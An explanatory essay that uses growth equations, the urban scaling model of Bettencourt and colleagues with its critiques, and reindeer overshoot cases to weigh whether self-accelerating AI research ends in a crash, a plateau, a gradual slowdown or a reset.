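# Does self-accelerating AI development end in a crash, a plateau or a change of kind?

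## Feedback, growth curves and the AI development loop

In self-accelerating AI development, AI systems do part of the research that produces more capable AI systems, so progress in AI speeds up later progress. A partial form already exists. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* that Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised.

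Self-accelerating AI development can't speed up forever, because nothing physical can. According to one argument from the study of complex systems, self-accelerating growth must reach a crisis and then collapse unless something resets the conditions of growth. It might instead level off, or slow gradually over decades. Comparing these possibilities requires some vocabulary for feedback, a little mathematics, and a picture of what happens inside an AI company.

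### Positive and negative feedback

Feedback occurs when the output of a process affects its later input. In a positive feedback loop, the output increases the later input, so growth leads to faster growth. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up a sound, the speaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound, which soon builds to a howl. Negative feedback counteracts change. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools and off when it warms, which keeps the temperature near a chosen level.

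Calling a feedback loop "positive" doesn't mean it is good, and such a loop can also run downwards, with each loss causing further losses. Nor does positive feedback imply endless growth. The howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker stops getting louder once the amplifier reaches its maximum power. In real growth, positive feedback often dominates while the quantity is small, and some form of resistance matters more as it gets larger.

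### Growth curves

One rule covers most of the curves that matter here:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the growing quantity, and dA/dt is how much it grows per unit of time. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly the present level of A feeds back on its growth.

At p = 0 there is no feedback, and A grows linearly, by the same amount every year. At p = 1, A grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. Its growth is proportional to its size, and every doubling takes the same time. Between these values, A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. When p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles dA/dt, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is called hyperbolic growth, and mathematically A reaches infinity at a finite date.

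Suppose that p = 2 and that A starts at 1 and takes 4 years to double. By then A is twice as large and dA/dt is four times as large, so the next doubling takes half as long, 2 years. The one after that takes 1 year, then six months, then three months. The sum 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ... approaches 8, so A would double infinitely many times in 8 years. The formula is A = 8/(8 − t), with t in years. The table compares this curve with a linear and an exponential one that also start at 1 and reach 2 after four years.

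| Years | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

At year 2 the hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three. With noisy data, the curves would be hard to tell apart for the first half of the period, although they end very differently. The date at which the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity is also sensitive to the exponent p. If the first doubling still takes 4 years, the curve reaches infinity in a little under 14 years when p is 1.5 and in almost 60 years when p is 1.1.

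The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied this arithmetic to AI in 1985, in a toy model that Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. If AI researchers running on those same computers took over the work of keeping the trend going, each doubling of computing speed would double their speed and halve the time to the next doubling. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, and computing speed would become infinite after 4 years. The model leaves out the increasing labour and capital that each doubling has required in practice, and the physical limits that chip progress will eventually meet.

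Such a date is usually called a finite-time singularity. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that anyone in the field expects anything to actually become infinite. A singularity in a model is better read as a sign that some factor the equation omits must take over before that date. The equation doesn't show what that factor will be, and it is as compatible with a gradual slowdown as with a collapse.

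Growth can also accelerate forever without any such deadline. Suppose the successive doublings take 4 years, then 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on. Each is shorter than the last, but their total has no limit, so A never becomes infinite by any date. Ten doublings take nearly 12 years and a hundred take nearly 21. Growth behaves very nearly like this when dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A). Forethought uses this example to show that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Evidence of acceleration is therefore not enough to support an argument that assumes a singularity.

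S-shaped growth adds a brake to the rule. The simplest version is the logistic curve, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is a ceiling. While A is far below K, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, that factor shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Adding a similar brake to hyperbolic growth makes the curve shoot up and then flatten.

For AI, the shape of the curve depends on what A measures. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating of playing strength. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, which gives the odds that one player beats another, and in those odds the same programs have improved exponentially. Taking the logarithm doesn't remove a singularity, because when a quantity goes to infinity its logarithm does too. But some measures can become infinite without anything strange happening.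 If A is the average time a system works between mistakes, it becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. Many recent models of AI progress avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by using software efficiency as A, meaning how much useful AI work a given amount of computing power yields.

### The AI development loop

The AI development loop is the positive feedback loop in which more capable AI does more or better AI research, which yields more capable AI. One turn of it goes roughly like this:

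1. Researchers choose a goal, for example to make training cheaper or to make a model more reliable at long tasks.
2. AI models propose ideas, write the code to try them, run the experiments and analyse the results, with varying amounts of human direction.
3. The changes that work become part of the company's training methods: better algorithms, better data, better ways to refine a model after its main training.
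4. The company uses these methods, and a large amount of compute (the computing power that trains AI, runs it and carries out experiments), to train a stronger model.
5. The stronger model takes over research work from its predecessor, and the next turn starts from a higher level.

AI models are much further along in some of these steps than in others. They are strongest at writing code. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Models are also good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. In one trial, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was based on the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers,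 and measured the share of that gap they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Invention looks like the weak step. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts by AI agents achieved at most 15% of its gains, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. This result is early and covers only one technique, so the exact figure should be treated with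 caution. How much the weakness matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which current models do well. If that is right, the loop can speed up considerably before AI becomes inventive.

People at OpenAI also still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company adds that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress will probably rise more slowly than the amount of code written or experiments run. Later measurements of the speedup support this caution to differing degrees, depending on what was measured.

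So far the loop has run through software alone. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two slower loops. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which make AI more capable. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which produce more chips. The loops differ mainly in their delays. Training a leading model takes about three months. Factories that adopt a new chip technology need many months to produce a useful stock of chips, and a new factory takes years to build. A further loop is financial. A better model brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute and more researchers. That loop is already running and needs no automated research, but it depends on customers and investors continuing to pay.

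### Good's argument and takeoff

The idea is older than any of these companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

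Good's argument gives a reason to expect the loop to close, but it does not establish how strong the loop is. Suppose the first such machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, yet even if the series continues forever, no machine is more than about 21% better than the first. For an explosion, the improvements must not shrink too quickly. In the growth rule, this means p must be above 1. For software, whether it is depends on the returns to research, and published estimates of those returns fall on both sides of the threshold.

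Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. The term covers both fast and slow transitions, including one that lasts ten years. In the 21% example, there would be no takeoff beyond Good's first machine.

### Four ways the acceleration could end

The possible endings are easier to tell apart if we separate a quantity's level (A) from its yearly gain (dA/dt) and its growth rate, which is the yearly gain as a percentage of the level.

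A crash is a fall in the level of AI capability. For that to happen, AI development would have to lose something it had, such as working compute, investment or the ability to run its best models. Training methods are harder to lose once many people know them.

In a plateau, growth slows until the level stays roughly constant, as on an S-shaped logistic curve. The ceiling might come from the limits of silicon chips, a shortage of training data, or the current approach to building models, in which case it could lie far below the limits of intelligence itself. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept rising along the same curve. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an S-curve far from its ceiling looks just like an exponential.

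In a gradual slowdown, the level rises without a ceiling while its growth rate declines. The growth rule produces this pattern for any p between 0 and 1. At p = ½, if one doubling takes 4 years, the next takes 5.7, then 8, then 11.3. Forethought notes that this could follow even full automation of AI research, because progress would suddenly speed up when AI took over the work and then slow again if the feedback was too weak to sustain it.

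The remaining possibility is that growth continues after a reset. A reset is a qualitative change in the rule of growth (its parameters, inputs or form) that lets growth continue when the old rule would have ended it. A new design that replaced the Transformer, the type of neural network behind current leading models, might be a reset, and the slower chip loops might provide another. Faster growth under the same rule is not a reset. In the worked example, A takes four years to go from 1 to 2 and six months to go from 8 to 16, but k and p stay the same throughout.

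These endings can follow one another, and for some years a plateau may be indistinguishable from a pause before a reset. The most important distinction is between a slowdown and a crash. Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and an initial growth rate of about 50% a year. At a level of 10, it grows 45% a year and gains 4.5. At 50, the growth rate has dropped to 25%, but the yearly gain has risen to its peak of 12.5. At 90, the growth rate is 5%, a ninth of what it was at 10, yet the level has risen throughout.

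A crash requires dA/dt to become negative. The growth rule keeps it positive for any value of p if k is positive, and so does a logistic curve that starts below its ceiling. A model of a crash needs something more, such as a resource that growth uses up or a limit that takes effect only after A has passed it.

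## The argument that accelerating growth must renew itself or collapse

One model of city growth has such an ingredient. In it, a city spends part of its output on supporting its existing population, which shrinks when output falls short of that upkeep. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) uses the model to argue that growth driven by innovation must renew itself at ever shorter intervals or end in a collapse of the population.

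### How output rises with city size

The argument starts from a comparison of large and small cities at one date. The comparison uses a scaling law:

Y = Y0 × N^β

N is a city's population, Y is a citywide total, such as residents' annual wages, and Y0 sets the general level. The exponent β shows how the total changes with size. At β = 1, a city twice as large has twice the total. At β = 1.15 it has 2.2 times the total, or 11% more per person. At β = 0.8 it has 1.7 times the total, or 13% less per person.

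Bettencourt and colleagues defined a city as a labour market, meaning an urban centre plus the surrounding places from which many people commute. They plotted the logarithm of each total against the logarithm of population and took the slope of the best-fitting straight line as β. The table gives some of their results.

| Quantity | β (95% interval) | Observations | Place and year |
|---|---|---|---|
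| New patents | 1.27 (1.25–1.29) | 331 | US, 2001 |
| GDP | 1.26 (1.09–1.46) | 196 | EU, 1999–2003 |
| Serious crimes | 1.16 (1.11–1.18) | 287 | US, 2003 |
| GDP | 1.15 (1.06–1.23) | 295 | China, 2002 |
| Total wages | 1.12 (1.09–1.13) | 361 | US, 2002 |
| Household electricity use | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) | 377 | Germany, 2002 |
| Length of electrical cables | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) | 380 | Germany, 2002 |
| Road surface | 0.83 (0.74–0.92) | 29 | Germany, 2002 |
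| Petrol stations | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | 318 | US, 2001 |

As a city's population grows, household needs rise in proportion. Infrastructure rises more slowly, because people in a large city share more of it. Wages, inventions and crime rise faster than population. The proposed explanation is that people in larger cities have more contact with one another.

In their supporting information, Bettencourt and colleagues roughly estimate how large this last effect should be. If everyone in a city dealt with everyone else, the number of contacts would grow as N², but nobody has the time or attention for that. They suppose instead that a resident of the largest city has 10 to 100 times as many productive contacts as a resident of the smallest settlement, which is 10 million times smaller. This gives a β between 1.14 and 1.28. The match with the data is encouraging, but the figure of 10 to 100 is a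 guess.

### The growth equation and its threshold

To get from a snapshot of many cities to the growth of one, the authors add a budget. Suppose a city needs R units of resources a year to maintain each resident, and E units to add a new one. If it uses all its output for these two purposes, then

Y = RN + E × dN/dt

Substituting the scaling law for Y and rearranging gives the growth equation:

dN/dt = (Y0/E)N^β − (R/E)N

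The first term is the growth rule dA/dt = kA^p, with β in place of the growth exponent p. The second term is the upkeep, which can make dN/dt negative.

Growth depends on β. If β is below 1, output per person falls as the city grows, until it only just covers upkeep, and the population levels off at (Y0/R)^(1/(1−β)). Animals stop growing for the same reason. Their energy use rises only as about the 3/4 power of their mass, so upkeep eventually takes all of it. If β is exactly 1, output per person stays constant as the city grows, and the population grows exponentially at a rate of (Y0 − R)/E.

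If β is above 1, output per person rises with size, and the outcome depends on where the city starts. It grows only if Y0 × N^β is larger than RN. Dividing both sides by N and solving for N gives a threshold, N*:

N* = (R/Y0)^(1/(β−1))

A city above N* grows, its growth raises output per person, and in the equation its population reaches infinity by a finite date. A city below N* shrinks, and its output per person falls further as it does. The supporting information of the 2007 paper has the inequality sign right, but the main text reverses it in two places, so that small cities appear to grow to infinity and large ones to collapse.

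For example, suppose β = 1.15, the threshold is 100,000 people, and E/R = 20 years, the paper's rough figure for how long a person takes to become productive. In a city of 1 million, output is then 41% higher than upkeep, and the population grows by 2.1% a year. In a town of 50,000, output covers only 90% of upkeep, and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year.

The time until the population becomes infinite, tc, is

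tc = −E/((β−1)R) × ln(1 − (N*/N)^(β−1))

For the city of 1 million this comes to 164 years. Far above the threshold, the formula simplifies to

tc ≈ E/((β−1)Y0) × N^(1−β)

The 2007 paper has R where Y0 belongs in this approximation. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn avoid the error in *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013). It affects the original estimate that tc is about 50 years for a city of a million, because that estimate treats R and Y0 as equal, which implies a threshold of one person. With a more plausible threshold, tc is much later, so the equation is a poor guide to when a crisis would arrive, even if its general form is right.

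### From boom to collapse

With fixed values of Y0, R, E and β, a city above the threshold keeps growing. The collapse comes from a further assumption, that the resources behind the growth are limited. As they become scarce, each resident produces less or takes more to maintain, so Y0 falls or R rises. Either change raises the threshold, and a growing city starts to shrink if the threshold rises above its current population.

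The threshold is very sensitive to scarcity because of the exponent 1/(β−1), which is 6.7 when β is 1.15. A 10% fall in Y0 doubles N*. In the example, a 29% fall would raise N* from 100,000 to 1 million, and growth would stop. A 35% fall would raise it to about 1.8 million. The city would then shrink slowly at first, losing 0.4% of its people a year and taking 113 years to halve. The next halving would take 66 years, and the rate of loss would keep rising towards 5% a year.

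The feedback also explains why the city doesn't settle at a smaller size. When β is above 1, output per person falls as the population shrinks, which causes further decline. If β were below 1, output per person would rise instead, and the decline would stop.

This holds only if the scarcity persists as the population falls. If the resource can recover when fewer people use it, Y0 may recover too, and the city could stabilise. Ecologists know of cases where scarcity persists and cases where the resource recovers. The 2007 model doesn't determine which would happen, because it has no variable for how much of the resource remains.

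The model by Bettencourt and colleagues also allows a plateau. Their supporting information replaces the upkeep term RN with R × N^γ. If γ is larger than both β and 1, upkeep eventually catches up with output, and the population settles at a stable size, whether it starts above or below it. For example, if β is 1.15, γ is 1.2 and Y0 is twice R, a small city's percentage growth rate rises until the city has about 3,300 people, then falls, reaching zero at about 1.05 million. Output rises more than proportionally with population throughout, but there is neither a singularity nor a crash.

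The case for collapse depends on upkeep rising more slowly than output. The paper's main text assumes that upkeep is proportional to population, but the paper also reports that costs such as housing rise faster than population, roughly in line with wealth. If total upkeep rises as housing costs do, γ is close to β, and it isn't clear which outcome follows. The abstract gives the danger as "stagnation or collapse", which is more cautious than the derivation.

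### Resets and the shrinking time between them

Bettencourt and colleagues propose that a city can avoid collapse by resetting its growth. Before scarcity takes over, a major innovation changes the parameters of the equation, and a new cycle of growth begins from the population the city has reached. In principle this can happen repeatedly, and each reset postpones the potential collapse.

A larger city has less time to find its next major innovation before it reaches the singularity. Far above the threshold, its growth rate is roughly (Y0/E)N^(β−1), and the time to the singularity is inversely proportional to that rate, so it shrinks as N^(1−β). At β = 1.15, a city ten times larger grows 1.41 times as fast and has about 29% less time, while a city a hundred times larger has half the time. The difference is greater nearer the threshold. In the worked example, going from 1 million people to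 10 million cuts the time from 164 years to 93.

The need for faster and faster resets can itself produce a singularity. Suppose each cycle ends when the population has grown tenfold, and the first lasts 50 years. The next ones last 35, 25, 18 years and so on. These intervals add up to only 171 years, so an endless series of major innovations would have to fit into that time.

To avoid this, a reset has to slow growth down as well as renew it. The date of the singularity depends on how long the city takes to grow through each size, so it can be postponed only if growth becomes slower at some of those sizes. If a reset doubled E, the cost of adding a resident, a city that had grown a hundredfold would have as much time left as it had at its original size. The ever-shorter intervals therefore follow from assuming that each new cycle has roughly the same E, Y0 and β as the last. The paper gives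 no independent reason to expect that.

Their main evidence is the population of metropolitan New York from 1780 to 2004, which grew faster than exponentially in several periods separated by brief slowdowns. The later periods were shorter. For each period, they estimated the time to the singularity and compared it with the population at the start. The formula fits well with β = 1.09, which means a city ten times larger has 19% less time before the singularity. They add that the history of world population and of technological change looks similar.

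This is suggestive, but it is a handful of cycles in one city. New York's growth paused and resumed, as it would with a series of resets, but this doesn't show that the city would have collapsed without them. Other processes could also produce an uneven record. *The growth equation of cities* (2020) builds a rival equation that has no cycles of innovation, only migration between cities, births, deaths, migration from elsewhere and random fluctuations.

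### Criticisms of the scaling evidence

The argument requires β to be above 1, but estimates of β depend on where a city's boundaries are drawn. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) defined the cities of England and Wales in more than 20,000 ways. They joined neighbouring districts above a chosen population density, then added the areas that sent more than a chosen share of commuters to each centre, and varied both thresholds over a wide range. Most quantities, including total income, rose in proportion to population however they drew the boundaries. For patents, β was less stable. It was above 1 when they included all cities with more than 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000 they could not rule out a value of 1.

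Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn reply that badly drawn boundaries generally hide the effect. If statisticians split a city into districts or merge two cities, the measured exponent tends to move towards 1. This is a fair warning about administrative boundaries, but it is less convincing against the English and Welsh results, because some of the 20,000 versions should have come close to the true labour markets, and income showed no effect in any of them. Arcaute and colleagues suggest that London may distort the whole system because it is an economic hub for the country and beyond.

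The choice of statistical model also matters. The usual method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the data, gives a village as much weight as a metropolis and assumes a particular pattern of scatter around the line. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (Leitão, Miotto and colleagues, 2016) applied five models with different assumptions to 15 datasets. Four quantities rose faster than population, three more slowly and four in proportion, while the results for the other four were unclear. For cinema attendance in European cities, changing only the assumed scatter moved β from 1.46 to 1.00. For 12 of the datasets, none of the five models fit well.

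These results support the growth argument more than the overall count suggests, because three of the four quantities that rose faster than population were measures of GDP. They covered the United States, Brazil and large cities across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For the United States, all five models gave a β between 1.11 and 1.14. Economic output seems to rise faster than population in many countries, though income in the United Kingdom again did not.

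A deeper problem is that the fitted curve accounts for much less of the variation in output per person than in total output. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, reanalysed the output of 366 US metropolitan areas and got the same exponent as the 2007 paper, 1.12. The curve accounts for 96% of the variation in total output but only 24% of the variation in output per person. The first figure is high largely because large cities have larger totals of almost everything. Even if output per person had nothing to do with size, a straight proportional line would account for 94% of the variation in total output.

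The data are so scattered that other curves fit about equally well, and these imply different future growth. In one that Shalizi tried, output per person rises with the logarithm of population. In another, it levels off in large cities, so their growth under the 2007 equation would be only exponential. He calls the extrapolation to a singularity "speculative at best".

Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn object that the logarithmic curve fails for small places. When fitted to murders in Brazil's metropolitan areas, it implies that towns of fewer than about 14,000 people have none. They also point out that the areas of settlements in ancient Mexico, some with as few as ten people, fit a power law. These are reasonable grounds for preferring a power law across the full range of sizes, but the singularity depends on what happens at the largest sizes.

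They concede that with the logarithmic curve, the growth equation has no singularity, and the population grows like the exponential of an exponential, as it does when growth is proportional to A × log(A). They add that the two curves are very hard to tell apart except close to the singularity. With the logarithmic curve, there would be no deadline for adapting, but a larger city would still reach any given growth rate sooner, so some pressure to adapt faster would remain.

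Even a reliable exponent above 1 need not mean that size causes productivity. Shalizi found that once he accounted for the local share of four industries, such as finance and professional services, the remaining effect of population was indistinguishable from zero. Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias (2024) point out in *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* that productive people may also move to large cities, and that a good harbour can make a city both large and rich. In their US data for 2020, average wages are only 4% higher in a city twice the size, which corresponds to a β of 1.06. At that value, a city ten times larger has about 12% less time before the singularity. The threshold is also more sensitive to changes in Y0, with a 10% fall raising it about sixfold.

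The most serious objection is that the 2007 paper measures β across cities at a single date, then uses it in an equation for how one city changes over time. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, show that the exponent across cities generally differs from the exponent within a city over time. The two are equal only if cities are, in effect, the same city at different stages of growth. In 19 cities with long records, built-up area grew roughly in proportion to population within each city, yet the exponent across cities was between 0.5 and 0.7. For wages in 363 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015, the exponent across cities stayed near 1.13, while the average exponent within cities was between 4 and 5.

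That last figure doesn't mean returns to size are enormous, because wages also rise for reasons unrelated to a city's population. If the population hardly changes, dividing wage growth by population growth gives a huge number. Bettencourt and co-authors had already warned of such spurious exponents in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time* (2020), and they prefer comparisons across cities for that reason. Their defence protects the scaling law but weakens the growth equation, which assumes that Y0 is constant. If wages rise over time regardless of population, Y0 is not constant. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn had accepted in 2013 that these changes in Y0 "cannot be ignored" and that real cities grow in more complex ways.

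The equation is therefore better read as a conditional argument than as an established law of cities. It shows what would follow if, as a city grew over time, its returns rose more than proportionally to its size and its upkeep rose in proportion to its size.

### Five premises to test on AI

The 2007 paper is about cities and does not discuss AI. It describes its conclusions as very likely to extend to companies, and it cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* on accelerating waves of technological change. Applying the argument to the AI development loop means replacing a city's population with AI capability and its output with the research that AI does. The resulting argument has five premises, each of which could be true or false regardless of what happens in cities.

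1. Returns are more than proportional. Greater AI capability must speed up AI research enough to make the growth exponent p larger than 1. The test has to follow AI research through time. A comparison of large and small AI companies in the same year would repeat the mistake of treating differences between cities as the growth of one city.

2. Some input is finite. AI research needs compute, electricity, data and money, and none of these can grow without limit. This premise is almost certainly true in the long run. What needs testing is which input runs short first, and whether that happens before or after AI has gone far beyond human ability at research.

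3. Under unchanged conditions, growth ends in a crash and not a plateau. The evidence from cities is weakest here. For AI, the premise requires a substantial upkeep cost, a shortage that pushes resources below that cost, and a decline that does not relieve the shortage. A city has to feed its residents every day. A trained model costs little to store but a great deal to run, so the answer may differ between what people know how to build and what they can afford to use.

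4. A reset is possible. Some qualitative change must be available that relaxes whichever limit has started to bind, and it has to come in time. A more efficient design for AI models might overcome a shortage of compute, for example, but do nothing about a shortage of reliable data.

5. Resets must come ever faster. This follows from the growth equation only if each new cycle has much the same parameters as the last. In AI it would mean that the time between qualitative changes has to shrink as capability rises. More capable AI might find the next change sooner, but a change that depends on new chip factories could not arrive faster than people and machines can build them.

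## When growth overshoots and crashes, and what in AI could fall

Growth that meets a limit can end in a plateau or a crash, depending largely on how late the limit takes effect and whether overuse lowers it. The logistic curve levels off smoothly because its limit acts without delay and stays fixed.

### How delay and damage turn a plateau into a crash

Imagine an island that can feed 100 reindeer. A herd of 10 arrives, and it would grow by 50% a year if food were unlimited. Its growth slows as the island fills up:

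N next year = N × (1 + 0.5 × (1 − N/K))

This is the logistic curve in yearly steps, where N is the size of the herd and K is the number of animals the island can feed. The herd levels off at 100 and never exceeds it.

Suppose a food shortage affects births and deaths only after two years, because the animals can first eat plants that built up before they came. The formula then uses the value of N/K from two years earlier. The herd is still growing by 28% a year when it passes 100, and it reaches 137 before the shortage stops its growth. It then falls to 73, rises to 119 and keeps swinging around 100 by smaller and smaller amounts.

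Permanent damage can turn these swings into a collapse. In the last two columns of the table, K falls every year by half the amount by which the herd exceeds it.

| Year | Herd, no delay | Herd, two-year delay | Herd, delay and damage | Animals the damaged island can feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 51 | 61 | 61 | 100 |
| 7 | 75 | 105 | 105 | 100 |
| 9 | 91 | 137 | 137 | 84 |
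| 10 | 95 | 134 | 134 | 57 |
| 11 | 97 | 117 | 114 | 19 |
| 12 | 99 | 95 | 78 | 0 |
| 14 | 100 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 100 | 119 | 0 | 0 |

The two delayed herds are the same size up to year 10, so only the state of the food supply would show which one was about to die out.

Without delay, the possibility of damage changes nothing here, because the herd never exceeds K and so never harms the island. With delay, the outcome depends on how severe the damage is. If K falls each year by a fifth of the excess instead of half, the herd drops to 39 and then recovers, but the island can now feed only 63.

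The same delay is harmless if growth is slow enough. A herd that grows by at most 10% a year doesn't overshoot with a two-year delay. Overshoot depends on how much growth happens during the delay. This is a reason to worry about hyperbolic growth in particular, because its doubling time keeps shrinking and any fixed delay covers more and more doublings.

### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

The best-known example of overshoot is a reindeer herd on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. The biologist David Klein published the standard account in 1968, and *NOTE TO FILE* (Lee, 2023) reprints it. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 24 female and 5 male reindeer on the island as a food reserve for a radio station that it soon abandoned. The island had no predators that could threaten them, and it had thick mats of lichen, their main winter food.

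By 1957 there were about 1,350 reindeer. The herd had grown by an average of 34% a year, according to the Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958). Klein counted 6,000 in the summer of 1963. In 1966 he found 42, only one of them male, and skeletons all over the island. Nobody saw the crash, but the state of the skeletons pointed to the late winter of 1963–64. The marrow had no fat left, a sign of starvation. No calves had survived since the die-off, and the herd later died out.

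There is good evidence of both delay and damage. In 1957 the reindeer were much heavier than those in domestic herds, even though they had already badly depleted the lichen on some of their winter range. By 1963 adults weighed about 40% less, and there were 47 reindeer per square mile, roughly three times the density earlier researchers had considered safe. The lichen mat was seldom more than 1 cm deep on the old winter range of St Matthew, compared with 8 to 12 cm on a neighbouring island without reindeer. The next winter was one of the worst on record in the region. Klein blamed the crash on a combination of overgrazed lichen, too many animals, their poor condition and deep snow. Lee adds that about two decades later only a tenth of the lichen had grown back.

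Miller, Barry and Calvert dispute this in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*. They think the winter would have killed the herd even if lichen had been plentiful. Klein had reported a drop from 75 fawns per 100 adult females in 1957 to 60 in 1963, but Miller and his colleagues traced the higher figure to an unrepresentative sample and put the ratio at about 60 in both years. The herd also grew by 28% a year between those visits. They argue that overgrazing would have caused a decline over several years, not a 99% loss in one winter. Crashes can also happen without crowding. On Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic, caribou numbers fell by 83% in the winter of 1996–97, when there were only 0.03 animals per square kilometre.

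Klein argued that weather wasn't the only cause, because reindeer on St Paul Island, which also had record snow that winter, survived well. The comparison is imperfect because St Matthew usually gets more snow and nobody measured it there. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* describes a later reconstruction by Klein and two climatologists, which found near-constant storms and a hard crust on the snow that kept the animals from their "already depleted food resources". So both sides accept that the weather mattered, but they disagree about whether a herd with intact lichen would have survived it.

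The steady growth before the crash on St Matthew supports Miller and colleagues, because in the numerical model growth fades over several years before the herd shrinks. So St Matthew is weaker evidence for overshoot than people might expect from its fame, and may mainly be a case of a severe shock. The earlier history of St Paul fits the overshoot theory better. Its first herd grew by 18% a year for 27 years, peaked in 1938 and almost vanished over the next 12 years, although Miller and colleagues suspect that bad weather caused the last part of the decline.

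Introduced reindeer populations don't always crash, either. On South Georgia they seemed to have stabilised at about 4,000 when Klein wrote, and he knew of no large die-offs on two of the Aleutian Islands. He thought crashes were more likely in simple environments where food was the only check on numbers. Growth tends to slow more gradually where predators or competitors also limit a population.

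### *The Limits to Growth* and the fate of unchecked loops

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) applied similar reasoning to the world economy. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model, World3, that linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. They explained in a later edition that overshoot requires rapid growth, a limit, and a delay or mistake in noticing the limit and responding to it. Overshoot becomes collapse if overuse lowers the limit.

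In the model's standard run, industry has to devote more and more of its capital to extracting scarce resources. Eventually too little is left to replace worn-out machinery, so output falls, and then population falls too. As in the model of cities, the cause is that growth can no longer meet the need for upkeep. When the team doubled the initial supply of resources, growth lasted longer and ended in a pollution crisis instead.

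Economists objected that World3 had no prices. When something becomes scarce, its price normally rises, which leads people to use less of it, look for more and develop substitutes. This negative feedback can start long before a resource runs out. *Models of Doom* (1973), by critics at the University of Sussex, also showed that steady yearly improvements in technology could postpone or prevent the collapse. The world's grain harvest more than doubled between 1950 and 1984. The reply to both objections is that new technology takes time and money, so it may arrive too late. The disagreement is about how long the delays are, which a general argument can't settle.

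Donella Meadows made a stronger claim in her essay *Leverage Points* (1999), that a system with an unchecked positive loop will eventually destroy itself. She added that such systems are rare because a negative loop usually takes over sooner or later. An epidemic, for example, may end because it runs out of people to infect or because people take precautions. Some check on AI's growth is certain in a finite world, but her claim doesn't show whether it will be early and mild or late and severe. She also thought that slowing a positive loop usually works better than strengthening the negative ones, which is consistent with the example of the slow-growing herd, where a two-year delay did no harm.

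Commentary on AI often blurs the distinction between leveling off and falling. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* argues that AI's growth will level off because every exponential curve eventually flattens, but it ends with the proverb that what goes up must come down. The history of technology supports the first idea much better than the second. When computer chips ran into physical limits, they improved more slowly but did not get worse.

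### What can fall in the AI development loop

Much of what AI research produces can't be used up, as lichen can by grazing. A published method stays published, and developers can keep a trained model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. If researchers ran out of good ideas tomorrow, progress would stall, but today's models would still work just as well next year. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is therefore an argument for a slowdown or a plateau rather than a crash.

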